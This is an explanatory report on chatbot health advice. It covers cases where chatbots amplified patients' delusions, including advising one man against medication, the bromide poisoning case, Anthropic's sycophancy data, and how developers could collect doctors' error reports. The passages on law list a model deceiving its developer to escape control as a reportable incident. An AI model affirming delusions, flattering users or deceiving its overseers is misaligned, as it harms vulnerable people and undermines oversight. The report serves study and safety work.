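Staff can record chatbot use more reliably if they ask about it. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) gives mental health professionals a guide to asking. AWARE stands for AI use, why, attachment, reality and risk, and effect on functioning. The questions below come from the guide, and the answers are Daniel's.

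| Subject | Sample question | What Daniel might say |
|---|---|---|
| AI use | "Which AI tools do you use? How often?" | One chatbot, about six hours a night |
| Why | "What do you find most helpful about AI?" | It is always there and never laughs at him |
| Attachment | "What is it like when you are unable to use AI?" | He panics, because he thinks the company is hurting it |
| Reality and risk | "Has AI changed your beliefs or treatment decisions?" | He plans to go to the company's office and free it |
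| Effect on functioning | "How, if at all, has using AI changed your sleep?" | He sleeps three hours and has stopped working |

Because of the fourth answer, Daniel's doctor now needs to find out whether he has a date or a weapon in mind, and whether he might hurt himself. Hudon and colleagues stress that AWARE does not assess the risk of suicide or violence, and that a worrying answer calls for an ordinary psychiatric risk assessment.

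The guide's creators say nobody has validated it. They based its five subjects on their reading of the literature, without formally consulting clinicians or patients, and intend the guide mainly for teaching. Its questions are sensible, but we don't know whether asking them reveals more problems than a psychiatrist's usual interview.

Hudon and colleagues also recommend recording in the patient's file how much they use the chatbot, what for, and whether it has affected their beliefs, treatment or daily life.

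### Treating the illness and limiting the chatbot

The London man's care shows what clinicians do in a severe case. In the emergency department he refused olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, partly because of the chatbot's advice. His doctors judged that he might accidentally harm himself or others and was too ill to decide whether to be admitted, so they detained him under mental health law.

On the ward he agreed to take olanzapine. Staff also gave him sleep medication, psychological therapy and information about the limits of AI health advice. His family restricted his access to his laptop, and his care plan included "no ChatGPT". Over two weeks his sleep returned to normal and his grandiose ideas weakened. He later accepted that the conversations had amplified his ideas, and agreed to continue the restriction at home.

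Because so much changed at once, we can't tell from this case whether removing the chatbot helped, and no trial seems to have tested the approach. Shah and Morrin compare the restriction to keeping acutely ill patients away from other sources of stress. They acknowledge that it limited this patient's right to receive information, but considered it justified because he could not make the decision himself at the time and staff kept the restriction under review.

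Daniel's doctor can't impose such a ban on someone who is well enough to decide. He could ask Daniel to stop using the chatbot at night, or to stop discussing his mission with it. He should also ask what would replace it, since a chatbot can ease loneliness, as it did for one Korean psychiatrist's isolated patient. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest adapting cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis to include exercises in which patients test what the chatbot has told them. The London man later gave the same prompt to a different model and was advised to see a doctor, but switching chatbots is not a treatment.

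Relatives can often describe changes that the patient doesn't see. In the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, the share mentioning a loss of insight was 38 percentage points higher among relatives and friends than among users. Relatives and friends may have been reporting more severe cases, but someone who has lost insight is also unlikely to report it. The London man came to hospital because his partner and a friend were worried, and his partner told staff about the conversations. Family members can also watch for the gradual warning signs described in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, such as compulsive use, poor sleep and withdrawal from other people.

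Østergaard advises people with severe mental illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, to be cautious about using chatbots at all.

### A new condition, or an old one with new content

The popular name for these cases is "AI psychosis", but *The Parallel Consultation* notes that it is not an established diagnosis. Psychiatrists disagree about whether it should become one.

Delusions have long featured the technology of their time. Moore, Anthis and colleagues mention a 1919 account of patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them, in one case through invisible wires. Radio and television later shaped the content of delusions without necessarily causing them. On this view, Daniel has a familiar illness, and a century ago his delusion would have involved a different machine.

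Unlike a radio, a chatbot can respond to a person's delusion by agreeing with it, adding to it and suggesting what to do next. The closest older parallel is *folie à deux*, in which one person takes on another's delusion. Au Yeung and colleagues also say that most reported cases involve delusions without the clear hallucinations or disorganised speech common in other psychotic illnesses. However, people who can hold long, coherent conversations with a chatbot are less likely to have disorganised speech in the first place.

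Some of the disagreement is about whether a new diagnosis would be useful. It could remind clinicians to ask about chatbots and give researchers a common definition. But the name implies that chatbots cause the illness, which nobody has proved, and it could draw attention away from other harms, such as suicidality and eating disorders. Existing diagnoses already allow a clinician to record that a chatbot triggered or prolonged an illness.

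*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on this question. The researchers searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at an American medical centre, and found 28 with a psychotic disorder that chatbot use seemed to have worsened. They then sorted the 28 by the chatbot's role.

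| Role of the chatbot | Patients |
|---|---|
| It amplified symptoms that were already there | 18 |
| It became the subject of the delusion | 6 |
| It set off symptoms in someone previously healthy | 3 |
| It developed a harmful story together with the patient | 0 |
| None of these | 1 |

Twenty-five of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before, so most were not new to mental health problems. Seventeen were in their first episode of psychosis, but given that history, this is weak evidence that chatbots make healthy people ill. Clinicians may also ask more questions when someone first becomes psychotic, which would inflate the share of first episodes. Surprisingly, none of the cases was recorded as a jointly written story, the feature that would most distinguish them from older cases. This may be because clinicians rarely read the conversations, and a brief note can record that a patient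 talked to ChatGPT without showing who added what to the story.

So far, the evidence better fits a known illness influenced by chatbots than a new illness, though the three people who had seemed healthy leave some doubt. The London doctors used an existing diagnosis for their patient, a drug-induced manic episode with psychotic features, but still wrote "no ChatGPT" in his care plan. A later count of cases by diagnosis would therefore show the role of drugs but not of the chatbot.

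## What can these encounters tell developers that their own data cannot?

Marta's doctor knows that the nerve is trapped at her elbow, while the company behind her chatbot knows what she typed and what the chatbot replied. Unless she shows the doctor the conversation or tells the company what the doctor found, neither can work out why she arrived with the wrong diagnosis.

| Fact about Marta's case | Does the developer have it? |
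|---|---|
| Her question and the chatbot's reply | Yes |
| The model's scores on medical tests | Yes |
| Her rating of the reply | Only if she gave one |
| Which fingers go numb | No, because she never typed it |
| What she remembered of the reply | No |
| What the doctor found | Only if she tells the chatbot or connects her medical records |
| The splint she bought | Only if she tells the chatbot |

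### What developers find in their logs

Developers have published several large analyses of their own conversation logs. Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026), in *How people use Copilot for Health*, sorted more than 500,000 health conversations that people had with Microsoft's chatbot in January 2026. In about 40%, users asked for general information. Nearly one in five concerned particular symptoms or a condition, and about one in seven of those were about someone other than the user, such as a child or a parent. Questions about symptoms and emotional health were more common in the evening and at night.

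A company can use this to design a better product, but the researchers point out that they observed "queries but not outcomes". They couldn't tell whether people saw a doctor afterwards, how people understood the reply, or whether it improved their decisions. Sometimes the researchers couldn't tell why someone was asking. A person who asks about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug, may be taking it or may just be curious.

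Microsoft's privacy protections remove further detail. Software deletes names and other identifying information, a language model writes a short summary of each conversation, and the researchers analyse only the summaries. Researchers reading a summary of Marta's conversation might learn that she asked whether numb fingers meant carpal tunnel syndrome, but they would have little reason to notice that she never said which fingers were numb.

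Logs are more useful for finding sycophancy, because much of it is visible in the text. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports on about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them, including 25% of those about relationships and 18% of those in which the user pushed back against Claude. Anthropic turned these patterns into training examples, and on relationship questions the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Because much else changed between the two models, the company can't say how much of the drop was due to the new examples. It also can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, and suggests interviewing people afterwards to find out.

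Users' ratings can even be higher when a chatbot's replies are worse. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude that could distort a person's view of reality, for instance because Claude had confirmed a questionable belief. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This is unsurprising, since people usually rate a reply before they find out whether it was right.

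The same researchers searched 1.5 million conversations for signs that a person had actually adopted a distorted belief, such as having acted on it, and found them in 0.048%, or about one in 2,000. They consider this a lower bound because someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) gives a small example of how little people report back. In 49 of 67 cases where a chatbot had advised someone on a purchase, the user sent no further message about it, and no user explicitly committed to buying anything.

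### Errors that look like good answers

Some failures are hard to find in a log because the reply looks reasonable. When the Korean psychiatric patient told a chatbot about only some symptoms, the developer would have seen a plausible diagnosis for those. Logs can at least suggest that something is missing. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) examined 11,000 real health conversations and found users who gave incomplete context or asked leading questions. But a developer who notices that Marta didn't say which fingers were affected still can't know that her little finger was numb.

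Misreadings are even harder for developers to detect. If Marta overlooked a sentence about the elbow, the developer has a record of a correct answer and no sign that anything went wrong.

A reply can also be true for most people but wrong for the person who asked. Developers could find more of these errors than they might expect, because people often reveal the crucial fact in another conversation. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories, which included 15,555 health conversations. An AI judge scored the safety of the replies, then rescored those in 5,657 of the conversations using a profile of what the user had revealed earlier, such as an ulcer or an operation.

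After seeing the profile, the judge rated about a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe as high-risk. Ratings changed most for fitness advice. In each country, the share of fitness conversations rated high-risk rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, presumably because exercise that suits a healthy adult can injure someone with a medical condition.

No clinician checked these scores, and seeing a list of someone's illnesses may make an AI judge too cautious. The researchers also measured risk and did not know whether anyone came to harm. Still, the result suggests that developers who score replies one at a time overlook information they already have. The method can't help when the person never typed the relevant fact, as with Marta's little finger.

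Slight leanings, such as the Sichuan chatbot's preference for tests over drugs, appear only when someone counts across many replies. Any developer could do this count with its own logs, but *Directional AI Advice* also needed the hospital's records to measure the effect on prescriptions.

### From 100,000 conversations to nine reports

Suppose doctors could report these false beliefs to the developer. The numbers below are invented, though the share of patients who tell the doctor about the chatbot is between the 12% in the Polish survey and the 34% in the Saudi survey.

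| Step | Share | Number remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Health conversations | – | 100,000 |
| The person comes away with a false belief | 5% | 5,000 |
| The person sees a doctor about it | 40% | 2,000 |
| The person mentions the chatbot | 18% | 360 |
| The doctor recognises that the belief is false | 50% | 180 |
| The doctor reports it | 5% | 9 |

The developer receives nine reports about 5,000 false beliefs. Because the shares at each step multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the number of reports. If doctors asked every patient about AI and 90% answered honestly, the developer would receive 45 reports. If half of those doctors then sent a report, it would receive 450.

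Nine reports are too few to show whether a new model is better. If the model stayed the same and reports still averaged nine per period, about 12% of periods would have five or fewer by chance. A newspaper story about chatbots could also double the number of reports without any change in the model.

A developer needs only one or two good reports to learn about a kind of failure it had not considered. If two doctors describe patients who never told a chatbot which fingers were numb, the developer can check whether its own chatbot asks.

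### Why the reports would be lopsided

Suppose a chatbot causes 1,000 false alarms and 1,000 false reassurances. Frightened people are more likely to see a doctor, so 60% of the false alarms lead to a visit but only 10% of the false reassurances do. Doctors then see 600 false alarms and 100 false reassurances. If they report both at the same rate, the developer will think false alarms are six times as common.

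A developer might respond to these reports by making the chatbot less alarming. More people might then stay at home when they need care, and hardly any of them would appear in the reports.

A developer that knew what share of each group saw a doctor could correct for this by dividing 600 by 0.6 and 100 by 0.1, which gives 1,000 for both. But finding those shares requires data on people who never made an appointment, which doctors can't provide.

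Severity could distort the reports in the opposite direction. People who were falsely reassured may be much sicker by the time they arrive, and a doctor is more likely to report a near-fatal delay than an unnecessary worry. If doctors reported 5% of the 600 false alarms and 30% of the 100 false reassurances, the developer would receive 30 reports of each. The two errors would look equally common, as they really are, but only because the two biases cancelled out.

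Doctors would also rarely report that a chatbot was right. For example, nobody had a reason to report the case of the Adelaide patient whose chatbot correctly recommended seeing a GP about a skin lesion. A developer that heard only about errors might make its chatbot so cautious that it stopped giving such advice.

### The man who replaced his table salt

The best-known case of harm from a belief about diet influenced by a chatbot shows how little a doctor may be able to report. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no history of mental illness and at first did not mention taking any medicines or supplements.

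The man's blood test seemed to show far too much chloride, but his other results did not fit. The standard test can mistake bromide for chloride, and his bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. Bromide was common in medicines a century ago, and too much of it can cause paranoia and hallucinations. He began hallucinating in hospital and tried to escape, so the doctors held him involuntarily. He improved over three weeks with fluids and an antipsychotic drug.

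He could not explain what had happened until then. He had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him, but found advice only on cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to experiment with cutting out chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

The doctors never obtained the patient's conversation. They guessed from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, and asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride. Its reply included bromide and a statement that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know.

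The patient may have received a reply similar to the one in the test, but the test can't confirm it, because he may have worded his question differently. The doctors thought he had probably read about other uses of bromide, such as cleaning. If so, the chatbot may have told him something true that he then applied to his food. He may also never have told the chatbot that he planned to eat bromide.

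A developer would need to correct the chatbot if it said something false, make its warning harder to overlook if the patient missed it, or train it to ask what the substance is for if it failed to. The case report can't show which of these changes would have protected the patient.

Others left out some of this uncertainty when they retold the story. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* states that the chatbot suggested swapping sodium chloride for sodium bromide. In Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, published in August 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson referred the reporter to the company's terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

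The doctors identified the poison from the man's blood before they knew about the chatbot, but most false beliefs leave no such trace. If he had instead stopped taking a drug he needed, the doctors might have treated the consequences without learning why he stopped.

### What a useful report would contain

A doctor who writes only that a patient used ChatGPT and was wrong gives the developer little useful information. The table shows what Marta's doctor could record instead.

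| What to record | Marta's case | Why the developer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The belief, in her own words | "I have carpal tunnel syndrome" | To know what she took from the reply |
| The evidence against it | Her little finger is numb and her thumb is normal | To check that the doctor is right |
| Her first question and the full reply | She named the illness but not the fingers | To tell a false reply from a misreading or a missing fact |
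| The chatbot, model and date | Taken from her conversation history | To find out whether the current model does the same |
| What she did | She wore a wrist splint for a week | To judge how much harm it caused |

Developers need the evidence because doctors make mistakes too. A developer that accepted every complaint could train its chatbot to repeat a doctor's error.

Patients can often supply the model and date. The people who donated their histories to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used ChatGPT's export function, and each exported conversation showed which model had answered. If the man with bromide poisoning still had his account and had agreed to export the conversation, his doctors might not have had to guess which model he had used.

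### Ways to collect reports

Medicine has systems for detecting harm that appears only after a product is in use. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that nothing comparable exists for chatbots' health advice. Developers and regulators could adapt several existing methods.

| Method | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reports modelled on those for drug side effects | Rare and striking harms | Mild or familiar errors, which few doctors would report |
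| Reports modelled on those for medical devices | Serious injuries, traced to a particular product | Harm that nobody links to the chatbot |
| Searches of medical records | Past cases, including ones nobody reported | Patients whose notes don't mention a chatbot |
| Public incident databases | New kinds of failure | Anything too ordinary to attract attention |
| A standing panel of professionals | How common false beliefs are among people who seek help | Rare errors, and people who stay at home |
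| Donated conversations | Errors in the text, and the model that made them | The examination and the diagnosis |

Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects of a drug to a regulator, whose analysts look for complaints that occur unusually often with one drug. Side effects are known to be under-reported, especially mild ones that doctors already expect. A chatbot would be harder to monitor this way because it may give different answers to two people who ask about numb fingers, whereas two tablets from the same packet are practically identical. The company may also have replaced the model by the time doctors notice a pattern.

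One advantage of device reporting is that the manufacturer must investigate serious injuries. A chatbot's developer would be well placed to do this, since it has the conversation. But whether a product counts as a medical device depends largely on its intended purpose, and OpenAI's terms rule out diagnosis and treatment. Someone also has to tell the manufacturer about an injury before it can investigate.

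Record searches depend on what staff chose to write down, as the Danish study of psychiatric patients showed, and incident databases depend on what people publish. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, includes both the bromide case and WKAR's story about librarians looking for invented references. The librarians' problem is much more common than bromide poisoning, but the database can't show this because it collects published stories rather than counting cases. A 2025 Psychiatric Times review of harm from mental health chatbots also relied on journals and news reports because, it explained, nobody had monitored such harm systematically.

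A standing panel would be better at measuring how common false beliefs are. Suppose 300 doctors each ask their next 20 patients whether they consulted a chatbot, and record what those patients believe and what the examination shows. If 15% of the 6,000 patients used a chatbot, and 10% of those hold a false belief, the panel has 900 AI-informed patients and 90 cases. Unlike the nine reports, the panel counts all the AI-informed patients, including those whose beliefs are true, so researchers can estimate the rate of false beliefs at 10%, give or take at least about two percentage points.

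The survey by Kim and colleagues suggests that professional associations could help with recruitment. Five emails to members and a coffee voucher worth about $7 were enough to recruit the 408 participants. But a panel's members would have to report on consecutive patients rather than memorable ones.

A panel of this size would probably miss an error that affects one user in 10,000. It would also miss people who never make an appointment, so researchers would need to survey the general public to find them.

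The panel lacks the patients' conversations with chatbots, so the doctors could ask each of the 90 patients to donate theirs. In the JUSTICE study of people with legal problems, about a third of chatbot users agreed to share their conversations. At that rate, the doctors would get about 30 conversations, each with a diagnosis attached. Having both could show how each false belief arose, but nobody seems to have tried combining them for the chatbots that patients choose themselves.

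### What confidentiality allows

A doctor can usually describe a case without naming the patient, but the details may still identify them. Live Science reported that the man with bromide poisoning was 60 and lived in Seattle, and anyone who knew about his illness could recognise him. The rarest failures are therefore the hardest to report anonymously, and developers are least likely to discover them on their own.

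It is simpler for the patient to send the conversation herself, because the doctor then doesn't have to disclose anything. According to Anthropic, every reply on Claude's website has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that share the conversation with the company. If Marta used Claude, she could press thumbs-down in the doctor's office and, if the form allows a comment, add that the nerve was trapped at her elbow.

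Lawyers have less freedom to report errors, because their duty of confidentiality covers almost everything a client tells them about a case. The chatbot conversation might also help the other side if it became evidence. With the client's consent, a lawyer might report only the type of error, for example that a chatbot gave a rule of English law to someone in Ohio.

A librarian can report an invented reference more easily than a doctor or lawyer can report an error, because the reference usually reveals little about the person who asked for it. A teacher can likewise report a false explanation of ordinal variables without identifying the pupil. Reports could therefore come most readily from libraries and schools, where errors usually have milder consequences than in medicine or law.

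Developers also limit what their own researchers can read. In a pilot programme described in August 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups study about 250,000 conversations each, but showed them only categories and percentages. Claude sorted the conversations, and the company acknowledges that Claude's mistakes are hard to catch because nobody can read the originals. Anthropic explains in an appendix that its software also drops any category with too few conversations or accounts. This protects people with unusual problems, but it can remove a rare failure from the results.

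### Whether the law requires reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents". SB 53 gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York also sets a 24-hour limit for an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

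Members of the public may submit reports as well, under both the text from the California Legislature and the New York law described in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A doctor could therefore use these channels in principle, but the bromide case would almost certainly not qualify. The laws cover four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
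- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to escape control, in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarises the law's definition of catastrophic risk as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a particular danger, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, crimes that a model commits autonomously, or loss of control. New York uses the same definition. The definition excludes risks from information that is otherwise publicly available, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and much ordinary health advice is available elsewhere.

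Even many deaths might not count. Suppose a chatbot wrongly persuades 60 people to stop taking a heart drug, and they die at different times over the following year. Their deaths would probably be 60 separate incidents, none involving a weapon, a crime or a loss of control.

Doctors might not learn much from the reports anyway. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that the public may not have access to them.

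A voluntary reporting channel would not need a new law. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe how they collect feedback, but in those descriptions neither company mentions a dedicated channel for professionals who find that a chatbot has misled a client. One may still exist, but a doctor with ten minutes per patient is unlikely to look for it.

### Whether better tests would make reports unnecessary

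A developer could reasonably object that a few biased anecdotes are a poor substitute for measurement. OpenAI has the most evidence for this view. Its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that automated monitors check ChatGPT's health replies, which number in the billions each week, and that the share with at least one suspected factual problem fell by 71% in two months. More than 260 physicians have helped review over 700,000 example replies.

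In a separate comparison, physicians wrote their own answers with unlimited time and internet access, but without AI. Other physicians judged that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, less often failed to ask for necessary context than the physicians did, and less often missed a warning sign or a need for referral. If chatbots now ask the right questions, fewer people like Marta will leave out the crucial fact.

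Tests are also becoming more like real conversations. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) simulates users who start with the same question but follow up differently, which changes the facts they reveal. Its health score measures how much of the necessary questioning the chatbot does. A test like this could detect a chatbot that settles on carpal tunnel syndrome without asking which fingers are numb.

These methods will probably prevent far more false beliefs than nine reports could, and a developer that had to choose between its tests and the reports should keep the tests. But a monitor for factual problems may not flag a generally true statement that is wrong for a particular person, or a correct one that the person misreads. OpenAI also gives only the relative fall in flawed replies, so the share that remains is unknown.

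The donated conversations were less encouraging. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of high-risk health conversations rose with each main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, although GPT-5.2 did better in two of the four countries. These findings are compatible with OpenAI's results, because the donations ended in February 2026, before GPT-5.5 Instant came out, and safety is a broader measure than factual accuracy. Later users may also have asked riskier questions. But a developer that relied on one measure could miss a problem that another would find.

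Developers also have to think of a problem before they can test for it. They could now easily test every new model with the doctors' question about chloride, in thousands of wordings, but few people would have thought of it before a man replaced his salt with bromide. Reports can give developers ideas for what to test, and the tests can then measure how often a problem happens without depending on who saw a doctor or filled in a form. Anthropic already does something similar with sycophancy. It takes conversations that users have shared through the feedback buttons and checks whether newer models handle them better.

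Medical records could eventually give developers some of the missing information. American users have been able to connect theirs to ChatGPT since July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). If Marta did this and her doctor's notes reached the app after her appointment, the chatbot would have access to the finding that the problem was at her elbow. But OpenAI does not train its models on these records or on conversations that use them, even if the user allows training on other chats. This protects patients' privacy, but Marta would need a separate way to consent if she wanted the company to learn from her case.
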